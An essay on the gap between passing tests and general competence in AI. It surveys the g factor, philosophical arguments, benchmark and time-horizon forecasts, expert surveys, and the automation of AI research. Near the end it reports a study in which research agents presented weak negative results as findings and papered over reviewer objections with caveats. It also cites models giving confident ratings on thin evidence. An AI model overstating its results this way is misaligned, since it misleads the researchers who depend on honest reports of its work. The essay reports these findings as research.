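Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak suggested testing a machine by sending it into a random kitchen to make a cup of coffee. Imagine a system that can learn every written field, so it can recommend treatments and derive equations, but fails this test because it can't find the cups.

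A system that can learn any field from a textbook may fail to make coffee in a strange kitchen only because it has no arms. Chen and colleagues argue that this should not count against it. They mention the physicist Stephen Hawking, who interacted with the world almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, and add that people would call an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. The philosopher Daniel Story replied on Daily Nous that this argument doesn't fit their definition, because they define general intelligence by the tasks humans can do but call that standard anthropocentric when critics point to tasks that involve the body. Their definition does specify "cognitive" tasks, so Story's objection depends largely on whether making coffee in a strange kitchen is one.

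A simple experiment would separate the need for a body from the need to adapt to one's surroundings. A human helper would wear a camera and do exactly what the system says. If the system gets the helper to try the cupboard above the sink, notices that the kettle isn't plugged in and realises that the jar marked "coffee" contains buttons, it lacked only a body. If it keeps sending the helper to a cupboard that isn't there, it has trouble adapting to what it finds. Conner similarly says that people who consider a body necessary are often thinking of the ability to respond to feedback from one's surroundings.

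The same kind of trouble would probably occur outside the kitchen. Hospital wards differ in where they keep things and in which staff know what, and a cardiologist has to work with those differences from the first day in a new ward. Rising scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that models have become much better at working out unfamiliar surroundings, at least in small artificial worlds.

The kitchen case also depends on what "any textbook" covers. There are textbooks of cookery, and a competent cook can cope with other people's kitchens. On the strictest reading, then, the case is impossible, because a system that fails in the kitchen has failed to learn one of the fields. The case is possible only if "any textbook" is limited to fields in which the work consists of reading, writing and talking. A system that could learn all of those fields would still learn a remarkable range of things, and one could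 reasonably call it generally intelligent at desk work. Whether to call it generally intelligent without that qualification is partly a matter of choice.

### Why one examination tells us so much about a person

When someone passes a cardiology exam, we assume she has many abilities the exam didn't test, such as finding her way around a new ward, remembering what a patient told her yesterday and asking a nurse to repeat something she didn't hear. Nearly every adult who can pass the exam has these abilities, so the examiners only need to test for what candidates might lack.

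Human test scores are also correlated. In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one kind of mental test tended to do well on others, and he summarised the pattern as a single common factor, *g* (Krakauer, 2026, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*). Researchers usually estimate *g* as the weighted sum of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people, typically 40–60%. It also predicts job performance, so a test score gives some information about how well someone will do work that is very different from the test.

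Psychologists disagree about why the scores correlate. Spearman thought a kind of mental energy was behind all of them. Godfrey Thomson thought that each test draws on many small processes and that any two tests share some of these. More recent theorists suggest that abilities help one another grow during childhood, as when reading builds vocabulary and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. If Thomson or the later theorists are right, *g* is a useful summary but doesn't cause anything. None of these accounts gives a reason to expect the same pattern in a machine that developed completely differently.

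Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023), found that a common factor explained 66% of the differences between language models, more than *g* usually explains among people. Krakauer reports that they used 591 models and 12 benchmarks. They declined to call the factor artificial general intelligence, partly because the tests were narrower than a full human test battery, and preferred the term general *achievement*. The distinction matters here because achievement is what a system has already learned, and the supposition is that it could learn any new field from a textbook.

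Krakauer collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. For the 19 models with results on all five of his core benchmarks, one factor explained 90% of the differences in their scores. Part of this comes from comparing old models with new ones. In a group of toddlers and adults, vocabulary would correlate strongly with how far people can jump, because adults are better at both. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the factor still explained 77%. Shared training text and tuning to well-known benchmarks could account for some of that 77%.

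On four benchmarks, the factor explained 92% of the differences among eight models released in the year after March 2023, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 on. Krakauer suspects that models began to specialise when developers started building them for long chains of reasoning. He calls the results provisional, and four models are too few to settle the question.

Even a very strong common factor would not make one examination as informative about a machine as it is about a person. Suppose a shop tests a hundred pocket calculators on addition, multiplication and square roots, and the ones with sound chips do better on all three. The shop would find a strong common factor, but no calculator could do anything except arithmetic. A factor describes how systems differ on the tests that researchers gave them. Krakauer's core benchmarks consist of questions and short programming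 exercises, so they can show that a model good at one examination is probably good at another, but not that it will notice a patient getting worse.

Melanie Mitchell, in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, argues that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a school problem about a boy who picks kiwis on three days. Researchers at Apple added an irrelevant remark that five of the kiwis were a bit smaller than average. In 2025 they reported that every model they tested did substantially worse on problems altered like this. Newer models may cope better, but her other point applies to them too. Tests for people make unstated assumptions, such as that the candidate hasn't memorised thousands of books, and a good score may predict nothing when an assumption is false.

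Chen and colleagues write that we apply a double standard, because we never look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, and we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have already provided. The philosopher Tim Maudlin replied on Daily Nous that the weaker evidence is enough because we know we are dealing with a person. In a grocery shop, we can recognize a real apple at a glance, but if we learned that many people had been working hard to make convincing fake fruit, we would be right to look more closely.

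Maudlin adds that a giant look-up table like Block's, even if nobody could build it, shows that behaviour alone never proves intelligence. This doesn't settle how strong behaviour can be as evidence of intelligence in a system that somebody could build.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a study in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The two often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models gave confident ratings. An exam graded only on the verdicts would not have revealed this difference, which matters in practice because a doctor who is equally confident on good and bad evidence is dangerous.

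Maudlin has the stronger argument about what an examination shows by itself. But his reply also suggests how a machine could earn the trust we give a human candidate. We can directly test most of what we assume about her, including whether she remembers yesterday's patient and knows when she is unsure. Once a system has passed tests of these ordinary abilities, we could learn much more about it from a cardiology examination than we can now.

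### Is there any such thing as general intelligence?

Some writers doubt that the conclusion means anything definite. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel reject the idea of ranking all intelligent beings on one line. Such a ranking would require listing every type of task, deciding how much each should count and combining the scores. If one way of doing this gave a system an intelligence of 3.56, another equally plausible way would give a very different figure. They understand general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, which varies by degree along many dimensions.

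The textbook-reading argument can accept all of this. Chilson and Schwitzgebel agree that chess programs are narrow compared with people by almost any plausible measure. A system that could learn any field would also be broad by almost any such measure. Their view also helps with the kitchen case, because they expect AI to combine superhuman ability with mistakes that few people would make, and hold that such mistakes don't by themselves show a lack of general intelligence. But they also hold that excellent results on one type of task don't justify assuming broad ability.

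Pinker goes further and calls the concept of general intelligence meaningless if it means a power to solve any problem. He excludes Spearman's factor from this criticism and compares it to horsepower, a real quantity that doesn't explain how a car moves. He defines intelligence as using information to attain a goal in an environment, so in his view there are as many intelligences as there are goals and environments. He asks why anyone should care whether the best autonomous driver would also, "out of the box", make a good babysitter.

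Aaronson admits that he can't define general intelligence either, but he thinks a clear example can replace a definition. He imagines a computer simulation of Albert Einstein that runs a thousand times faster than the original. Given the physics of 1904, it would discover special relativity within hours. He argues that almost anyone would call it superintelligent, so whether such a thing can exist is an engineering question, not a philosophical one.

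Pinker replied that Einstein was "no Einstein" in many areas, including world affairs, where Einstein thought only a world government could save humanity. Pinker argued that running him faster would only produce the same bad advice sooner. He added that science would still have to wait for experiments, and that extra speed helps little in searching an enormous space of possible theories. Aaronson answered the point about search by saying that his example already included Einstein's talent for finding shortcuts through that space.

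The textbook-reading argument can use Aaronson's method, since it needs only a sufficient condition. Pinker's reply also has less force against its example. Einstein's brilliance in physics didn't carry over to politics, but the system in this argument is stipulated to be able to learn any field from a textbook, including political science. It needn't be able to look after children at the start, provided that it can learn to. Pinker could still predict that engineers will never be able to build such a system, but that would give him no reason to withhold the word "general" if they did.

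## How forecasters have treated the step from tasks to general competence

Forecasters have to define what would count as AGI for anyone to be able to check their predictions of when it will arrive. General competence is hard to observe directly, so they mostly use success at particular tasks as a proxy. They differ in which tasks they choose and in how much they allow for abilities those tasks don't test.

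### Etzioni's AI doctor

The simplest method is to name one task that seems to need so many abilities that a machine could do it only if human-level AI were close. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, used this method in an article for MIT Technology Review in early 2020. He called his warning signs canaries, after the birds miners took underground to detect gas. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* reprints the article in full with a critic's comments.

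One of Etzioni's canaries was an AI doctor. He wrote that programs could already analyse medical images with superhuman accuracy, but that this was "only a narrow slice of a human doctor's job." An AI doctor would also have to interview patients, consider complications, consult other doctors and cope with unanticipated circumstances. His other canaries were human-level driving, a substantive conversation on a rich topic, and a machine that sets its own learning problems, as a learner driver does when she decides to work on parallel parking. He left out victories at games such as Go because human engineers had done most of the work of framing the problem.

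Etzioni's claim is more modest than the textbook-reading argument, since he took an AI doctor to be a sign that human-level AI was approaching, not an example of it. The critic agreed that it would be a sign, because a doctor has to be good at many different things at once and at combining them. But Etzioni thought there would be ample time to prepare after such a sign appeared, while the critic replied that there would be little time if the signs really showed that human-level AI was near.

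Etzioni's conversation canary has since died. His example was Amazon's Alexa, which had no answer when he told it that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large. Current language models handle such remarks easily. Driverless taxis carry passengers in several American cities, but only within limited areas. The AI doctor is harder to judge. Models can now interview real patients and suggest diagnoses, but the clinical studies stop well short of a machine running its own practice. Etzioni set no threshold, so people who agree on the evidence could still disagree about whether this canary has died.

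Cremer and Whittlestone (2021), in *Artificial Canaries*, propose a more systematic way to choose warning signs. Experts list milestones and map which ones depend on others. A milestone that many others depend on makes a good warning sign. This is better than relying on one person's intuition, but the map is still based on experts' beliefs about what each ability requires. Such beliefs can be wrong. In 1979, for example, Hofstadter thought championship chess would require general intelligence.

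### Metaculus's combinations of tests

Requiring a system to pass several tests makes it harder to succeed with a trick that works on only one of them. Metaculus has two long-running questions that set such a requirement, and they differ mainly in difficulty.

| | "Weakly general" AI | "General" AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conversation | A Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize | A two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges try to expose the machine |
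| Questions | 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, and the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | At least 75% in each of 57 subjects and 90% on average, on a multiple-choice test |
| Other skills | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a detailed model car from written instructions, and solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems |
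| Median forecast, July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |

A single system must pass every test in its column and be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on a question, or to report its progress while it plays the game or builds the car. These rules are meant to exclude a bundle of unrelated programs, which is also what the breadth premise is about.

In an August 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), the median forecast for the weaker question was April 2027. Eleven months later, the median had moved 16 months further into the future, although models had improved enormously. A likely reason is that the criteria have become awkward to check. The Loebner competition no longer runs, a model pre-trained on the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, and somebody has to test the model on an old Atari game. The median may therefore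 depend as much on how the question will be settled as on what machines can do. The median for the stronger question has barely moved this year. It was September 2032 in a March copy on Longterm Wiki.

Even the stronger question requires only short tasks. The conversation lasts two hours, and building the car might take a few days. Neither question includes a task like treating a patient, finding out three weeks later that the drug hasn't helped, and changing the plan. In *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, a user of the play-money betting site Manifold raised the related objection that a rigid model that couldn't develop new abilities for itself might still meet all the criteria. Traders put the chance that the question is too weak at 76%, but only a handful took part.

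People outside forecasting sites also draw conclusions about whole jobs from short tests. In a July 2026 keynote, published by AI as Normal Technology as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan said that the public tends to misinterpret rising benchmark scores as a sign that AI agents will soon take everyone's jobs. He did not rule that out, but argued that evaluations should also cover the other things that matter when people use a system in practice.

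### Time horizons

The research non-profit METR measures how long a task can be before a model starts to fail at it. It pays skilled people to do a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to AI models. For each model, it fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts success half the time.

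In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its current tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for the same model. The choice of success rate matters a great deal, because a 16-hour task is much more responsibility to give someone than a three-hour one.

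Most jobs require more than 80% reliability. If the 50% horizon is exactly 16 hours and the curve is logistic, as METR assumes, the 50% and 80% horizons imply a 99% horizon of about four minutes. This is only an illustration, because so few tasks provide evidence about the far end of the curve. A worker can also check a result and try again, which makes a first failure less serious, but only if the system or somebody else can recognise a bad result.

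METR's tasks also leave out much of a programmer's job. A computer usually scores the result, and the worker doesn't need to know a company's history or deal with colleagues. In 2025 METR compared automatic scoring with human review on 18 tasks from real open-source projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of the solutions reviewers examined was ready to use. The code often worked but lacked adequate tests or documentation.

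A forecaster who extrapolates the horizon has to decide how long a task must be before success at it amounts to doing the job. Suppose the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in May 2026 and doubles every four months, roughly its recent rate. It would reach a working month (about 167 hours) in April 2028 and a working year (2,000 hours) in June 2029. If it doubles every seven months, as METR's 50% horizon did on average between 2019 and 2025, the dates are September 2029 and October 2031. We can use the measurements to help choose between these doubling times, but not to decide whether success at a month-long task is enough.

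### The AI Futures Project's models

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, made this judgment explicit in the timelines forecast for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group predicted when AI would do all the coding work of an AI company's best engineer, much faster and more cheaply. One method started with RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored research-engineering tasks. The forecasters estimated when models would match the best humans on it, then added time for each thing the tasks left out, such as working in very large codebases, working without ready-made feedback and handling several projects at once.

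Adding time to a forecast for each gap between a benchmark and the job is more candid than treating the two as equivalent, and it lets critics dispute each addition separately. But forecasters had little data on how long any of the gaps would take to close, so the additions were mostly the judgments of a few people.

The group's other method extrapolated METR's horizon, with substantial weight on the possibility that each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Under that assumption the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes four months, all the later ones together take

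4 × (0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + …) = 36 months,

so tasks of every length come within reach after 40 months. The blogger titotal objected in 2025 that a curve like this reaches infinity whatever the data look like. The forecasters' reason for using it was that the extra skill needed to go from a one-month project to a two-month project seems smaller than the extra skill needed to go from one day to two. Someone who can plan, keep notes and notice mistakes for a month can probably do so for a year.

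If that is right, there is a point at which success on tasks turns into general competence, at least in software. The curve's shape is based on this assumption, so it can't be evidence for it. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (April 2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead put the current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. The accelerating curve predicts a shorter doubling time, but a single change of pace would also produce one.

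### Ngo on training and generalising

Richard Ngo's *AGI Safety from First Principles* (2020) distinguishes two approaches to building AI, and the distinction explains why the same test results can support very different forecasts. In the task-based approach, developers train a system on each task they want it to do. Ngo compares this to electricity, which is useful almost everywhere, although people had to design each appliance. In the generalisation-based approach, a system uses what it learned elsewhere to do new tasks with little or no training on them. Ngo expected this approach to matter most for jobs like running a company, where the results of each decision take months or years to appear and nobody could give a machine enough practice.

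We can infer little about cardiology from METR's results if models have long horizons because they were trained on software tasks in particular. Developers would have to repeat that training for medicine, where practice is slower and answers are harder to check. But if the horizons come from general skills, such as planning and catching one's own mistakes, a model that can complete a two-day software project should soon manage long tasks in other fields. The supposition describes a system that generalises, because its only preparation for a new field is the textbook and perhaps some supervised practice.

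Pre-training gives current models a broad base, and developers then train them on enormous numbers of particular tasks, so a good score rarely shows which kind of training produced it. Ngo's later definition of a "t-AGI" (2023) explicitly requires breadth. For example, a system is a one-day AGI if, on most cognitive tasks, it beats most human experts who have a day to work. METR's 16-hour figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes mostly from software tasks, so it doesn't qualify the model as a 16-hour AGI.

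### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed published AI researchers four times. It asks some of them when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks others when the full automation of labour will arrive, meaning that machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The table gives the years by which each has a 50% chance of happening, according to the combined answers.

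| When researchers answered | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

The 2016 date for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). Only some of that survey's 352 respondents were asked about full automation, and their combined answers gave it a 50% chance of happening within 122 years. The last row comes from the edition AI Impacts published in September 2026, as reported in Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). That edition covers 1,580 researchers, about one in ten of those invited, and probably underrepresents people at the leading AI companies.

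The gap is very strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. A consistent person should expect machines to be able to do every occupation no later than they can do every task. Reluctance to hire machines can't explain the difference if respondents followed their instructions, since AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) told them to "Think feasibility, not adoption."

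Portfolio reports that the surveyors aren't sure of the reason, though differences in the definitions and in how they asked may contribute. Respondents who were asked about occupations considered particular jobs first, such as surgeon, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. People who read "every task" may instead picture a long list of short, well-defined problems like those in a benchmark. If so, researchers implicitly believe that doing a job takes more than doing the tasks that the word "task" brings to mind, which is the difference between exam competence and practical competence. The later date would then be the more considered one, but the inconsistency is also a reason to distrust both dates.

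Some of the precision also comes from the analysis. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that analysts must fit a full probability curve to the few points each person gives and then combine the curves, and that both steps require judgment.

An earlier survey by Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, asked what share of paid human tasks machines could do, which avoided all-or-nothing definitions. Attendees at three AI conferences in 2018 gave a median of 21.5% for that year, 60% after ten years, 90% after 25 and 99% after 50. They expected the rise from 90% to 99% to take as long as the rise from 21.5% to 90%. If most occupations include a few of those last tasks, a machine could do 90% of paid tasks and still be unable to do most jobs alone.

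A similar difference appears in answers from non-experts. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic survey published in October, found that 39% of US adults expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Only 5% of US workers expect it to be able to do at least 80% of their own current work by then. Among Anthropic's staff, the figures were 91% and just over half. These answers can be consistent, because a single discovery could come from a narrow system. People also know their own jobs in more detail than they know a Nobel laureate's, so they may see more obstacles.

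### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Neither of AI Impacts' definitions requires general intelligence, because ten thousand separate machines, each for its own task or job, would satisfy both. The Forecasting Research Institute used a definition that requires a single, commercially available system. In every mainly non-physical occupation, that system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, while costing no more than five times as much as the professional.

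In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts for the chance that, before 2100, most panellists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert said 80%. Assuming that agreement comes, the experts' median date for it was 2050, with a one-in-four chance of it coming by 2039. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on earlier questions, gave 2047. These are forecasts about what other panellists will say. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, it changed its wording after readers objected to how it had presented an earlier question of this kind.

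AI Impacts' "every task" standard is even more demanding than the institute's in most respects. It includes physical work, allows no exceptions and requires machines to be cheaper than people. Yet the researchers who answered AI Impacts in late 2024 gave an earlier date, 2042. The comparison is rough because the two groups are different, but people seem to give later dates whenever they have to think about whole occupations.

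Experts disagree even about whether AGI already exists. In an October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers, 22.3% thought it does, while 52.4% thought it needs a fundamental breakthrough, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll's definition of AGI included tasks other than those the system was originally trained for, which is close to Ngo's idea of generalisation.

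### The record in both directions

Sceptics have repeatedly underestimated how soon machines would pass tests. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT the midterm from his labour economics course and graded its answers a D. He bet the AI researcher Matthew Barnett that no AI would get A's on five of six of his exams before the end of January 2029. In March 2023 GPT-4 took the same midterm and Caplan gave it an A. One exam couldn't settle the bet, but most of the progress for which he had allowed six years had already happened.

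Caplan had thought his questions tested understanding rather than memory, so his mistake resembles Hofstadter's about chess. An A in labour economics doesn't show that GPT-4 could do an economist's job, which includes finding a good question, getting the data and noticing errors in it.

AI experts have also underestimated progress on tests. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Claude Mythos Preview reached 3.1 hours on METR's chart on 8 May, before the survey closed. The experts' median date for an eight-hour horizon at 80% was 2030. Getting there from 3.1 hours takes about 1.4 doublings, or less than ten months even at the slower rate of one doubling every seven months. The forecast therefore makes sense only if progress slows sharply.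 FrontierMath scores also rose steeply, and people seem to find it hard to believe such trends will continue.

Predictions about jobs, by contrast, have more often overestimated AI. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outperform them within five years. Programs did become good at reading many kinds of scan, but the United States now has more radiologists than it had in 2016. Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, which Etzioni called a narrow slice of the job, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

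Employment is an imperfect measure of AI's competence, because demand for work can rise when it becomes cheaper. Doctors may order more scans, for example, when scans cost less. Economists don't expect even very capable AI to put most people out of work quickly. In a study described in Futurism's *Economists Starting to Admit They May Have Been Wrong About AI*, economists were asked to suppose that by 2030 AI could do years of research in days and act as independently as a chief executive. They still expected 59.3% of working-age Americans to be in the labour force, compared with 61.9% now.

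In early 2025, METR tested whether AI tools sped up real programming work. Sixteen experienced programmers did 246 tasks in open-source projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed on a random selection. The programmers had expected the tools to save them 24% of their time, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%, but the work took 19% longer with the tools. Programmers now delegate far more to much better models, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools. But models were already scoring well on programming benchmarks at the time, and both groups had assumed that those scores would carry over to real projects.

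Judging by the record, forecasters should expect machines to pass a new test sooner than experts predict, but to take longer than enthusiasts expect to go from passing the test to doing the job.

### AI research as the current test

AI research is now the most closely watched case of this step. AI companies have strong reasons to automate it and unusually good data on it, and many forecasters think a machine able to do AI research could help build systems that do everything else. If they are right, competence in a single field would lead to general competence, though only after more research.

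On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security reports in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks still needed human intervention. "Intern" therefore seems a fair description, since interns also get defined tasks and a supervisor.

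Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how an agent does research without a supervisor. They gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 of model use, computing for experiments and access to the web. The researchers who wrote the originals then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers.

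The agents did all the engineering without help, but the authors scored the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like the authors' own, but they tested them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and presented the weak negative results as findings. Each agent dropped its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach after that. Both finished with hours to spare and more than half of their model budget unspent.

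The agents' most revealing failure was in how they responded to feedback. Kirgis and colleagues told them to have AI reviewers check their drafts, and over dozens of rounds the reviewers never recommended acceptance. The reviewers raised many of the problems that the human authors later found, so the agents had much of the information they needed, but they added caveats to the papers instead of designing better experiments. Ryle described the same difficulty in a weak chess player who has memorised good advice and can't act on it.

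Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew a machine had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Conference reviewing is also erratic, and Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers that NeurIPS accepted. But the two machine-written papers were far below the borderline, and a run on one of the questions with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software reproduced nearly all the same failures. The study had no human comparison under the same conditions. The human authors had spent months on their papers, and a good researcher with only six days might also have produced something unpublishable, but probably would not have left half the budget unused.

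Company figures since then show agents doing much of the work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that by November Claude had written more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, and that OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for every human workday. It concludes that the leading companies are close to completely handing over the *execution* of AI research. On Anthropic's own scale, AI at least "collaborates" in over 90% of the company's research and development, but in August it led only 26%, still under human supervision.

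These figures come from the companies and measure how much work agents do, not how good their judgment is. A company could have agents do all of its coding while people still chose the questions and decided when a result was good enough, which the agents failed to do well in the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it on more papers with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.
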